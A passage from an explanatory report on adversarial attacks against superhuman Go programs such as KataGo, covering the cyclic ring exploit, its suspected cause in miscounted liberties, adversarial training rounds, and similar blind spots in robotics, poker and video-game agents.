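$$r_i = r_{i-1} + \ell_{i-1}$$

A second total arrives from the right in the same way, and each stone adds both totals to its own liberties. Four black stones with four liberties between them give these numbers:

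| Stone | Own liberties | Total from the left | Total from the right | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Every stone gets the right answer, and later layers don't change it because nothing arrives from beyond the ends of the line. The method also works for groups with branches, provided no stone sends a total back to the neighbour that supplied it.

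A ring has no ends. Suppose that 16 black stones form a ring around a three-by-three area and have only three liberties left, each next to a different stone. One running total travels clockwise and another anticlockwise. Consider a stone that has no liberties of its own, and suppose that the stone opposite has none either. After eight layers the two totals have each covered half the ring, and the count is three, which is correct. But the totals keep travelling. After 16 layers each has gone all the way round and includes all three liberties, so the count is six. After 32 layers it is 12. In general, once the totals have gone round a ring with *L* liberties *k* times, the count at stone *i* is

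$$\ell_i + 2kL$$

If a white stone replaces the black stone on the far side, the ring becomes a line of 15 stones and the count stays at three, no matter how many layers follow.

An error of this size would decide a capturing race. If the white stones around the ring have six liberties, White wins the race against a group with three but would lose against a group with 12. A network that made this mistake would rate the ring as safe, and the program would play elsewhere. Stopping the count after eight layers would fix the error for this ring but not for every group, since a 15-stone line needs 14 layers to carry the total from one end to the other.

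A correct method has to record which points it has already counted. Wu notes that programmers also often leave out this record when they write a program to explore connected points. Without it, the program is shorter and needs less memory, and it works well unless the connections form a loop. He thinks the correct method would likewise take up more of a network's capacity and be harder to learn.

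Small rings cause the network no trouble. The eight stones around a one-point eye fit into an area that a few layers can cover, and they appear constantly in training. The network also has to recognise them to judge whether a group has two eyes.

KataGo's network doesn't have to count the liberties on the current board, which complicates this account. According to Wang and colleagues, ordinary code computes the counts and supplies them to the network as inputs, because Go programs sometimes failed to notice that a very large group was about to lose its last liberty. But a group's safety also depends on its eyes, its connections and the liberties it could still gain, and the network has to work these out. If the network counts something twice, it may be this broader measure of safety and not the current liberties alone.

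### Breaking the ring

The online essay questioned whether the hypothesis fully explains the failures, because KataGo solves other problems in which a group has liberties on its inside. Wu replied that this supports his explanation, because if KataGo handles such groups correctly without a large ring and fails with one, the ring must be causing the failures.

He had tested this by editing positions that KataGo misjudged. He broke the ring but kept the other features that matter for the fighting, including that the ring's stones surround an enemy group. He could do this because stones connect only along the lines of the board. Where a diagonal pair of black stones crosses a diagonal pair of white stones, neither pair is connected, so the black ring is broken but the white group inside still can't get out. KataGo consistently misjudged the positions with a closed ring and judged the edited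 ones correctly. It made no difference whether most of the liberties were outside the ring or shared with the group inside.

Wang and colleagues made pairs of similar positions by changing the colour of one or two stones or moving a stone by one intersection. In one pair, taken from a real game, the change affected the score by at most one point and did not alter the liberties, the best moves or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless evaluated the two boards very differently.

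These comparisons are strong evidence that the closed ring causes the error, but weaker evidence that it does so through double counting, since any method that goes wrong on closed loops would produce the same results.

### What changes inside the network

To look for the mechanism, Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output, for paired positions with and without a ring. Each layer they studied produces many grids of numbers called channels, with one number for each point on the board. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the entire board between the paired positions. Earlier layers showed no comparable difference.

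The team also compared nine versions of KataGo on the same ringed position. The two most recent had trained on ring positions that Wu added after learning of the attack. All nine had similar activations up to about layer 11. The latest version clearly diverged from the 2022 network starting around layer 16, and especially from layer 21. In layer 26, it differed most in the channels that had separated ringed from unringed positions.

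Two further checks support a link between these channels and rings. When the ringed group was safe for other reasons, the difference in the channels was smaller but still visible. When the ring was already broken and the team moved an irrelevant stone, the channels showed nothing unusual.

The two comparisons agree, so the channels are unlikely to have stood out by chance. However, Wang and colleagues caution that the channels may not be the root cause, because the retrained network begins to diverge several layers earlier. The study also does not show what the channels calculate. It would support Wu's hypothesis if they calculated a quantity that tracks a group's liberties correctly on a line but grows too large on a ring. The team suggests targeting the channels in experiments that alter the network directly.

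Other researchers had already tried to find out how Go networks count liberties. In the 2023 discussion of the online essay, Haoxing Du, who had studied the policy network of the program Leela Zero, said that a group working on a related problem "didn't get very far". She still thought that getting a rough idea of why the cyclic attack works was probably not that hard.

### Why training left the error in place

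Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in less than 0.1% of normal games. He says a notable case comes up among top professionals only every few years and usually makes the Go news.

Errors this rare cost very little in ordinary play. Suppose that such a ring appears in one game in 1,000 and that the error turns half of those games from wins into losses. The win rate then falls by

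$$0.001 \times 0.5 = 0.0005$$

or 0.05 percentage points. For a program that would otherwise win exactly half its games against an equal opponent, this is a fall from 50% to 49.95%, which corresponds to about a third of an Elo point. Detecting so small a difference with reasonable confidence would take about four million games, nearly as many as Wu used to train the first published KataGo.

If an adversary can produce a ring in every game and KataGo still loses half of those games, the drop in KataGo's win rate grows from 0.05 percentage points to 50.

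Training adjusts a network to reduce its average error, so it gives little weight to mistakes this rare. A network with limited capacity gains more average strength by improving at common positions. The 2022 network's training may have included as many as about 57,000 games with a dangerous ring, but these would be only 0.1% of the total, and the simpler method worked in the rest. Wu also found that the network learned some kinds of ring more easily than others.

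Wu changed KataGo's training so that a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games started from positions with rings. About two months later, its predictions for many such positions had changed dramatically and were still improving. This suggests that the scarcity of rings in earlier training had limited what KataGo learned about them, although the extra training did not remove the weakness.

### A program without the convolutions

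If the error came from passing information between neighbouring points, a network that doesn't depend on this should avoid it. Tseng and colleagues tested the idea with a vision transformer. This type of network divides the board into small patches, here two points by two, and lets every patch draw on every other patch in each layer, so information can cross the board in a single step. Wu had said before this experiment that he had no idea whether transformers would do better.

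The team kept KataGo's inputs, output layers and search, and replaced the convolutional layers between input and output. They trained the new program only by self-play, starting with 4 layers, then 8, then 16. They estimated that training would take 563 GPU-days with an efficient setup, but the actual runs took 1,247 because they used a slow number format.

The transformer needed more search than KataGo to play well. The team estimated its rating at 3863 Elo with 32,768 visits a move, 14 points below the highest human rating on record at the time, and at 3974 with 65,536. It reached ninth place on the Go server KGS. It won two of its three games against professionals, according to FAR AI's page *Vision transformer*. Its only loss was to Ryan Li, who used the Flying Dagger, a notoriously complicated opening. Earlier programs had also misplayed this opening, and Wu had corrected KataGo by adding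 positions from it to the training, but the transformer had not trained on those positions. Li agreed to avoid the opening in the rematch and lost by four points.

The original cyclic adversary had never played against a transformer, but it won 2.5% of its games against the new program at 512 visits. As with Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, the adversary plays too weakly to have won by playing better Go. The team then trained it further against the transformer for about 409 GPU-days, again estimated for an efficient setup. After this training, it won 78% of its games at 65,536 visits, a level at which the team rates the transformer as superhuman.

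In one of those games, the adversary had its inner group in place by move 49, and the transformer completed the ring around it at move 248. The transformer captured the inner group, but the adversary played back into the space and built another. By move 283 the transformer could no longer save the ring, and it lost the stones at move 335. Kellin Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand when it used 65,536 visits. He found this the easiest of the attacks he tried against the programs in the study by Tseng and colleagues.

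The team repeated the ring-breaking test on a smaller, 11-by-11 board. In a position that Black is winning, the transformer with 512 visits estimated White's winning chance at 79.9% on average. After the team swapped a single stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which is about right. The transformer therefore makes the same error as KataGo.

For comparison, the team trained a small convolutional network in much the same way. It also lost heavily to the adversary trained against the transformer, so that adversary was not exploiting a weakness specific to transformers. Both networks became vulnerable early in training, and further training made them stronger but no less vulnerable. At equal strength, the transformer was slightly less vulnerable to the original adversary. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that combines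 convolutional and transformer layers. According to Tseng and colleagues' summary, this network is more robust than a similar convolutional network but still vulnerable.

Tseng and colleagues found that the transformer was still highly vulnerable on a board of 13 by 13 lines, while the original attack works against KataGo from 12 by 12 upwards. Rings are smaller on small boards, so the transformer should have done much better there if its problem were that 16 layers are too few to judge a large ring. The researchers conclude that a few more layers would probably not help, though a much deeper transformer or some other design might.

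### What the experiment leaves

The experiment shows that the blind spot doesn't require convolutional layers, but it doesn't show that Wu is wrong about KataGo. The same simple counting method could be easy for both kinds of network to learn, since a transformer can also pass information between neighbouring points, though it isn't limited to them. Wu's argument about the rarity of rings applies equally to the transformer, which learned from ordinary self-play games.

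Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause. The network plays both sides, so if it wrongly rates a ring as safe, neither side is likely to try to surround it. The ring then often survives, and the rating seems correct. A different opponent that attacked rings would expose the error. In the discussion of the online essay, Tony Wang mentioned that some researchers who study games between learning programs consider it textbook knowledge that simple self-play fails to produce unexploitable players.

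The other possible cause is deep learning in general. Neural networks may tend to learn a method that works on nearly all their training examples, even when a slightly more complicated one would work on all of them. If so, a program trained without self-play could have the same blind spot. The transformer experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because all the programs in it learned by self-play.

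Both explanations may be true. A commenter on the online essay imagined a network that cannot recognise rings in general but can learn to defend against them in one corner of the board. An opponent would move its attack to another corner, the network would learn to defend that corner and lose its defence of the first, and the cycle could continue around the board forever. In this example, the network's design makes the correct response hard to learn, and repeated play keeps producing defences that work in only one corner.

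### Why more search does not correct the error

Search does not make the network's error harmless, even though a program that looks far enough ahead will reach the position in which the opponent captures the ring. The search depends on the same network, which rates the ring as safe until the capture is very close.

The network is likely to give a low probability to moves that attack a ring it wrongly rates as safe, so the search rarely visits them. Even when the search finds the capture, it averages the result with those of other continuations. If 99 positions after a move have an estimated winning chance of 0.99 and one has a chance of 0, the average is still 0.98. The search has to return to the losing line many times before the move looks bad.

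Wang and colleagues measured how much search KataGo needs to overcome the error. They chose ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits a move, and their expert found the last position in each where it could still have won. They then gave KataGo more visits and recorded whether its top choice was a winning move.

| Visits | Positions with a winning move ranked first |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
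| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

Search clearly helps, including for the transformer, whose estimate of White's chances in the small-board position fell from 79.9% at 512 visits to 6.5% at 2,048. But the amount needed can be surprisingly large. The team examined six other positions in which the capture came only three moves after the decisive mistake. KataGo got none of them right with 5,000 visits and five right with 500,000. It got the sixth right with 2.5 million visits, but not with one million.

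These positions came from games against an early version of the adversary, which had trained only against opponents using up to 256 visits and had not yet learned to set up the capture further in advance. Tseng and colleagues point out that the decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture, so an attacker can respond to deeper search by preparing a longer trap.

Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games in which the final adversary had beaten KataGo at one million visits. They gave KataGo one billion visits to choose a move in each position, around a hundred times as many as programs typically use in computer tournaments. It chose a losing move in all five.

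## Can the blind spots be trained away?

Since extra search doesn't reliably correct the error, the obvious fix is to train the network on the positions it gets wrong, which is called adversarial training. Tseng and colleagues tested the version that KataGo's developer had adopted, then built a more thorough one. Each version stopped the attacks it had been trained against, but the team then trained a new adversary that beat it.

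### Three standards for a repair

No realistic repair will make a Go program unbeatable, so Tseng and colleagues defined three more modest standards.

The first is human robustness, which means that the program never makes a losing mistake an ordinary player would have avoided. The test involves an imaginary observer who knows everything about the game and can hand individual decisions to a player of ordinary skill, who doesn't know what will happen next. The program fails if that player would consistently and intentionally win games that the program loses.

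The word "intentionally" excludes habits that protect a player only by luck. Some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead. This wastes moves, but it can also remove stones an attacker was planning to use. As these players improve, they drop the habit and lose the protection.

The definition slightly favours the human, because being asked to take over hints that the move matters. But a human hardly needs the hint against the attacks on KataGo. To stop a cyclic attack, the player only has to capture the small group inside the ring before the ring is captured, and Tseng and colleagues say an amateur can do this virtually every time.

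Training-compute robustness measures how much computation an attacker needs. For a victim π, it can be written as

$$R_p(\pi)=\min_{\pi_{\text{adv}}}\left\{\,C(\pi_{\text{adv}})\;:\;\Pr(\pi_{\text{adv}}\text{ beats }\pi)\ge 1-p\,\right\}$$

where *C* is the computation spent on training the adversary, which may use no more computation per move than the victim. With *p* = 0.5, this is the cost of the cheapest adversary that wins at least half its games. Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so an experiment can only show that the cost is no higher than a certain figure. A copy of the victim would win half its games against the original, so the figure for *p* = 0.5 can never exceed the cost of training the victim. The useful number is therefore the adversary's cost as a share of the victim's.

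Inference-compute robustness measures how quickly the program's results improve as it searches more. Almost any opponent whose own search is fixed will win less often as the program's search increases, so the researchers used a copy of the program with a fixed number of visits as a baseline. If an adversary's win rate falls more slowly than the copy's, the extra search corrects the blind spot less than it corrects ordinary mistakes.

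### Training on hand-made positions

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions he had written by hand, based on the cyclic adversary's strategy. He later raised the share as Go players found new kinds of ring. The adversary that had won 97% of its games stopped winning only after several hundred million training steps. Wu claimed only a partial fix, titling his 2023 announcement "KataGo should be partially resistant to cyclic groups now".

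The attackers then trained an existing cyclic adversary further against a repaired network until it found an attack that worked. They did this three times, and Wang and colleagues carried out the first.

| Network attacked | Adversary | Additional training | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | original cyclic adversary, retrained | 1,155 GPU-days | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| December 2023 | "continuous" cyclic adversary | 1,098 GPU-days | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
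| May 2024 | "big" cyclic adversary | 293 GPU-days | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |

The continuous adversary got its name because the team kept replacing its opponent with the latest KataGo network during training. This adversary nearly always builds the same shape inside the ring, whereas the original adversary's shapes varied. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the repair closed off many other possibilities and forced the adversary to specialise.

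In February 2024, Wu added positions from this adversary's games to KataGo's training, and this time the fix worked faster. Against the May 2024 network, the continuous adversary won 3% of its games at 4,096 visits, down from 65%. But the big adversary, which started from the same 2023 adversary as the continuous one, could still win with larger, more oblong rings. Its win rate was still rising when the team stopped training it to save computation.

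The big adversary also wins games against older networks. It won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the continuous adversary that had trained against that network. The weakness to larger rings therefore existed before Wu's repair of February 2024.

Pelrine also learned to play both of these attacks by hand. *Positional adversarial training*, a page of annotated games on FAR AI's website, describes his attempts against the December 2023 network. He tried the continuous attack more than 20 times before he won, at 512 visits. In the failed games he built and surrounded the ring, but KataGo detected the danger in time.

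He succeeded by disguising the last threat. He arranged the position so that his decisive move also threatened to cut off and capture the ring's tail, which is a valuable and normal thing to do. KataGo let him take the tail. It could still have saved the ring and kept a considerable lead by capturing part of the group inside, but it played elsewhere and lost everything.

The big attack was much easier, and Pelrine won on his third attempt against KataGo at 4,096 visits. These results come from one expert playing a network that was not the newest, but they show that the repaired program still made mistakes a person could learn to provoke.

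### The gift attack

The team also looked for blind spots in KataGo that did not involve rings. They took an early snapshot of the original adversary, from before it had learned the cyclic attack, and trained it against the December 2023 network. It won 91% of its games when that network used 512 visits, well above the level at which the network surpasses humans. Training the adversary took only 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

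The adversary's method depends on superko, the ban on repeating a whole-board position. Suppose KataGo has a single stone next to an adversary group that is nearly dead. KataGo needlessly adds a second stone beside the first, and the adversary captures both by playing one stone. KataGo would normally capture that stone in return, but doing so would put a single KataGo stone back where the first one was. This would repeat the position from before KataGo added the second stone, so superko forbids it. KataGo has to play somewhere else first, and the adversary then completes a second eye, which saves its group.

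Tseng and colleagues found this behaviour strange, because giving away the two stones would gain KataGo nothing even without the superko rule. KataGo had also trained with the rule, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids. A plausible explanation is that superko hardly ever changes which move is best, so self-play did little to teach the network the exception. After the team told Wu of the attack, he checked older networks and found they misjudged the same positions.

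In one published game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offers the adversary two stones at move 206, when this is still harmless, and repeats the offer several times in two parts of the board. After move 263, the adversary has an eye at the top, and another such offer there would save the adversary's whole group. KataGo makes that offer at move 344 and is still ahead, but it makes the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and loses by 10.5 points.

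More search defeats the gift attack far more easily than it defeats the cyclic one, probably because the whole sequence takes only a few moves. Pelrine reproduced it when KataGo played without search, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. He could set up the right shapes and keep the rest of the game close, but KataGo didn't offer the stones. The team thinks the adversary has also learned to balance the value of moves elsewhere on the board so that the gift looks attractive, which is hard for a person to imitate.

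Wu's next round of training stopped this particular attack from working. The gift adversary lost all 200 of its games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's repairs used a small number of special positions, and months passed between rounds. Tseng and colleagues therefore built a more intensive version in which an adversary and a defender took turns training. They began with the unrepaired 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each of nine rounds, the defender trained until it could beat the current adversary, and then the adversary trained against the new defender.

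The defender played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. This is a much larger share than Wu used, and the method doesn't require an expert to compose positions. However, the program became somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the original 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final defender.

With 256 visits, each defender soon won over 95% of its games against the adversary it was training against. It rarely reached 100%, which is odd given how badly the adversary plays otherwise. The final defender also beat all the earlier adversaries, probably partly because its training data still included games from every previous round.

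The final adversary nevertheless won 59% of its games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training it, including the whole series of adversaries that led up to it, took 26% as much computation as training the defender. It won with another cyclic attack, this time with a very small group inside the ring. To a human player, the attacks differ subtly from round to round and are all about equally easy to defend against.

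This last adversary had trained against every intermediate version of the defender, an advantage that a real attacker would probably lack. The team therefore trained two more adversaries against only the final defender.

One attacker started from the early snapshot also used for the gift attack. It rediscovered the rings and won 81% of its games against the defender at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender. It still won 13% when it played without any search of its own. Its games look chaotic, with many stones left one move from capture, and KataGo loses by filling the last liberty of its own group, which a person could avoid by playing almost anywhere else.

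But this adversary won only 4% of its games at 4,096 visits, and further training did not help. The other adversary, which started from the original cyclic adversary, won 91% at 512 visits but failed when the defender searched much more. It also stopped improving.

| Adversary against the final defender | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Share of defender's training computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
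| Adversary from the ninth round | | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| New adversary from the early snapshot | 81% | 4% | | under 5% |

The final defender's inference-compute robustness is thus good against the new adversary but poor against the ninth-round adversary, whose win rate fell by only 17 percentage points when the defender searched 16 times as much. The defender fails the inference-compute standard because that standard depends on the worst opponent. It also fails the human standard against both adversaries.

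### Is the hole shrinking or moving?

In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a thread on a Go forum, one contributor had anticipated the disagreement over these results by asking whether KataGo's weaknesses were like those of image classifiers. Training a classifier on one pattern of altered pixels leaves it just as vulnerable to a slightly different pattern. The alternative was that the weaknesses involved a few clear concepts, such as passing and rings, which KataGo could learn one at a time. It would not need to judge every ring correctly, because search could make up for the remaining errors once the network was roughly right.

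Good evidence supports the view that blind spots can be trained away. Every attack that KataGo trained against became nearly useless, and the repairs took little computation. In the first of the nine rounds, the defender's win rate against the original cyclic adversary stopped rising after 14 GPU-days of training, while training that adversary had taken 2,223 GPU-days. Over the whole contest, the attackers used 18 times as much computation as the defenders. *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary, reports that new attacks on the repaired programs take more computation to find than an attack on an undefended KataGo. The new adversaries also win less often against heavy search than the original did.

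The other reading starts from the fact that none of the repairs lasted. After each one, the cyclic attack came back in a form that a human would consider the same attack. The additional training needed to beat KataGo's official networks also fell, from 1,155 GPU-days to 1,098 and then to 293, while the attackers' win rates rose. These figures leave out the compute used to train the earlier adversaries that each new one built on, but a real attacker could build on them too, because published attacks remain available. Tseng and colleagues attribute the drop from 1,098 to 293 to a slow training schedule and bad luck in the earlier run, and do not think that the later network was easier to attack.

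The blind spot seems to have been large from the start, and each repair covers the part that somebody has found, so it is slightly misleading to say that repairs move it. If repairs replaced old weaknesses with new ones, the latest adversary should do badly against older networks, which would lack the new weakness, but it usually does well against them. The adversaries in the nine-round contest could beat the defenders from earlier rounds, the big adversary beats older KataGo networks, and Wu found the gift weakness in networks that predated the attack.

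Whether more training can remove the blind spot depends largely on how many variations remain. Rings differ in size and location, in the group inside them, and in the stones around them, and these features can combine in a great many ways. The experiments suggest that little of what the network learns from one kind of ring carries over to others. The defender needed separate training for variations that people handle with a single idea, which is to count the liberties and capture the stones inside in time. If more carried over, a modest number of further rounds might be enough.

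An adversary that stops improving is also weak evidence of safety. During the contest, the adversaries in rounds five, six and eight stopped improving and won few games against the defenders of their rounds. Those defenders looked secure, but the ninth-round adversary later beat all three. The new adversary's 4% win rate at 4,096 visits could therefore mean that the final defender has become hard to attack, or only that one training run failed.

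Tseng and colleagues still think a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, and they see the resources needed to produce the attacks as the main obstacle. More efficient methods of finding them would help. Training against a varied population of opponents, or with a method that aims at equilibrium, might also help. In *Ars Technica article about go*, luigi passed on a more playful suggestion to also train KataGo on toroidal Go, a variant in which opposite edges of the board join up and rings are far more common.

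The team also mentions defences that update the program while it is under attack, unlike the fixed victims in these experiments. A program that changed after each defeat would be harder to exploit, but it would have to learn how to counter the attack from a few games, and the experiments above needed far more.

### KataGo since 2024

The latest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues report attacking is from May 2024. It was not the strongest available at the time, as Wu had released the first in a series of larger networks that same month. The team did not attack the larger network because their modified software could not run it without further engineering.

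According to KataGo's training site, volunteers had contributed more than 93 million training games by April 2026, and the run was still active. The site added a strong new network in March 2026, which an outside researcher had trained mostly on KataGo's public data, and a larger one in April. The release notes for KataGo version 1.16.5, from May 2026, list bug fixes, faster training methods and experimental support for training transformers, but nothing about cyclic attacks.

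By early August the transformers were in regular use. AI Sensei announced in *Transformers are here* that its game-analysis service had switched to KataGo's strongest transformer network, and promised fewer misreadings in complicated fights. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and it concerns ordinary play. A new release of KaTrain, a graphical interface for KataGo, included KataGo 1.18.1 that month.

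It is unclear whether the cyclic attack still works against KataGo's 2026 networks. They may be much more resistant, since they are larger and have had more time to learn from rings. But the change to transformers does not guarantee this, because the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained had the same blind spot. KataGo's published ratings don't measure resistance to the attack, because they come from games between KataGo networks, which do not try to build rings. According to the training site, relying on such games may also inflate the ratings slightly. A fair test would require training a new adversary against one of the 2026 networks, and no such result appears to have been published.

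### Two champions and two kinds of victory

In August 2026, Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that the best programs were now beatable. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a user-uploaded article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reports his remarks. According to Ke, people had beaten strong programs with very weak ones, then found that humans could do the same. He said that the player pretends to be hopeless and makes messy moves, and the program follows along and slowly collapses. He claimed that this works even when the program starts with nine extra stones, and that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about it.

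This is weak evidence about the programs of 2026. The article has no game record and does not name the program, its version or how much time it used for each move. Ke also did not claim to have found the method himself. He may have been describing the results of Wang and colleagues or later imitations of them, since their work also includes a weak adversary, a human who copies it and a nine-stone handicap.

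His explanation is also too broad. The adversaries' strange moves work when they lead to a particular kind of position that KataGo misjudges. Playing badly is not enough to beat it, as the adversaries' many losses show. His claim about AlphaGo is plausible because attacks on similar programs have succeeded, but nobody can test it with the games he played.

A month earlier, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, had beaten KataGo in a very different way. He won a three-game match in Seoul by two games to one, with a two-stone handicap that Korea JoongAng Daily valued at roughly 18 points. The time limits also favoured him. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that Shin had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns.

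Shin resigned the first game on 17 July after 245 moves. He had been well ahead until he made a serious error in the lower-right corner, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. He won the second game two days later by 4.5 points, and the third on 21 July by 11.5.

In the second game, Shin Jin-seo planned to leave KataGo less of the board to fight over. He steered the opening into a long, well-studied sequence that settled about a quarter of the board in 53 moves, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. He later cut a large white group in two and kept his lead through the fight. In the third game, he built territory and avoided complicated fighting.

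These are the methods of a strong player protecting a lead. Shin spent months studying KataGo beforehand, and his preparation clearly mattered, but the accounts of the games describe no ring, no gift and no sudden collapse by KataGo from a position it had evaluated as winning. He did notice one possible weakness, telling The Korea Times that KataGo "doesn't take desperate risks" even when it is behind. That may make a lead easier to hold against KataGo than against a human who gambles, but it is a matter of playing style and doesn't require KataGo to misjudge the position.

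The match roughly shows how far ahead of the best human KataGo is in ordinary play. Some analysts had expected a gap as large as six stones, so two is surprisingly small, although three games are too few to measure it well. Shin said before the match that beating such a program without a handicap was currently impossible. Afterwards he said he could not be confident of beating it consistently even with two stones. Pelrine, a much weaker player, had given a KataGo-based program nine stones and won.

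## Do programs for other games have such blind spots?

Wang and colleagues adapted their attack on KataGo from an earlier attack on simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained adversaries against programs that had learned physical contests by self-play. Robots with human-like bodies competed in a penalty shootout, a race in which a blocker tries to keep a runner from reaching a line, and a form of sumo. In the fourth contest, four-legged "ants" wrestled.

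### Robots that win by falling over

The victims had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents. Each adversary trained against one fixed victim for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. This took about eight hours on four processor cores.

In the race, the adversary wins 86% of the time, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker. It lies on the ground in a contorted position and never stands up, and the runner falls over without touching it.

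To find out why, the researchers blinded the runner. Whatever the blocker did, the runner's network received the same typical starting position for it.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | at most 1% |

The runner does better against an ordinary blocker when it can see its opponent, but far worse against the adversary, even though more information would never make an ideal reasoner do worse. The adversary therefore wins because its posture disrupts the runner's network, not because it gets in the way.

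Strange behaviour alone doesn't explain the result. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games in the race and in sumo, but they won as many as 30% to 50% of the penalty shootouts.

The attack worked less well in sumo, where a player who falls over loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary opponents did. The adversary did much worse when the wrestlers were ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an ant's body gives the adversary fewer ways to confuse the victim, because its joint positions take only 15 numbers to describe, compared with 24 for a humanoid's. The two bodies also differ in how easily they topple, so the comparison is not conclusive.

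As with KataGo, further training defended against one attack but left the system vulnerable to others. It cut the adversary's win rate in the race from 87% to about 10%. A runner trained only against the adversary lost its skill against ordinary blockers. A runner trained against both kept most of that skill, though its loss rate against the ordinary blocker rose from 48% to 57%. New adversaries then beat both retrained runners at least as often as before, by lying where the runner would trip over them.

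These victims were far from superhuman, and a small error can make a walking robot fall. KataGo has neither weakness, so the Go result is stronger evidence.

### From football to chess

Timbers and colleagues attacked a copy of AlphaZero as part of a broader project, described in *Approximate Exploitability* (2022). They wanted to estimate worst-case performance in games too large for an exact calculation, without the poker-specific knowledge that earlier estimates relied on. Their learner searches with a model of its opponent, much as the adversary of Wang and colleagues does, and they used it in several two-player games. Their success against AlphaZero at Go is weak evidence about the other games.

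In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) looked for weaknesses in TiZero, a leading program for simulated football. His search method, MADRID, divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball is. It repeatedly alters a situation and measures how much better a reference program would do there than TiZero. It keeps the worst situation found for each cell and each reference program, producing a map of weaknesses across the pitch. Some involve the offside rule. However, MADRID can place the ball and players anywhere, whereas an opponent could exploit a weak situation only by reaching it in a real match, as the adversaries in Go had to do from an empty board.

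Poker programs had very large weaknesses. Two-player no-limit hold'em is too big to solve directly, so programmers used to solve a simplified version that treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes. In 2017, Lisý and Bowling tested these programs with a local best response, an opponent that knows the program's strategy, works out how likely each hidden hand is, and picks the action that would earn most if nobody bet again. Moravčík and colleagues reported the same year that a local best response beat leading programs by more than three big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hand. That is four times what a player loses by folding every hand. These programs used no neural network to judge positions.

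The evidence from video games is more anecdotal. In 2017, OpenAI's program for one-on-one Dota 2 beat top professionals, but OpenAI soon reported that players had found odd ways to beat it. One was to lure dozens of computer-controlled soldiers into chasing the player around the map while the program's defences wore down. OpenAI's later program for the five-player game did better, winning 99.4% of 7,257 public games in 2019 and losing to only 29 teams.

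In StarCraft II, the professional player MaNa lost five games to DeepMind's AlphaStar and then won a live game in January 2019. He repeatedly flew a few units to the edge of AlphaStar's base, and each time AlphaStar turned its whole army around to respond. This looks like a blind spot, but it was one game, against a version that had trained less than the ones that beat him.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr found in 2023 that Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program modelled on AlphaZero, sometimes evaluates a position and its mirror image very differently. They did not turn these errors into a way of winning games. No published attack seems to let a weak player reliably beat a leading chess engine.

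### Programs that aim for an equilibrium

Some training methods target worst-case performance directly. The best known is counterfactual regret minimization, which poker programs use. The program plays both sides for many rounds. At every decision point *I* it keeps a running total, called regret, of how much more each action *a* would have earned than the strategy it was using, and it bases its next strategy on these totals:

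$$R^{T}(I,a)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[v^{t}(I,a)-v^{t}(I)\right],\qquad \sigma^{T+1}(I,a)=\frac{\max(R^{T}(I,a),0)}{\sum_{b}\max(R^{T}(I,b),0)}$$

Here *v<sup>t</sup>(I,a)* is the value of choosing *a* in round *t*, *v<sup>t</sup>(I)* is the value of the strategy the program used, and σ gives the probability of each action in the next round. Suppose a player in rock-paper-scissors chooses scissors against rock and loses a point. Rock would have drawn and paper would have won, so their regrets are 1 and 2, respectively. In the next round, the player therefore chooses paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third.

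The strategy may keep cycling from round to round, but in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, its average over all rounds approaches an equilibrium. If neither player's average regret exceeds ε, a best response to the average strategy gains at most 2ε.

The program also weights the values by the probability that chance and the opponent's moves lead to the decision point, ignoring the player's own probability of going there. It therefore keeps correcting its play in situations it would normally avoid, whereas KataGo learns mostly about the positions its own play produces.

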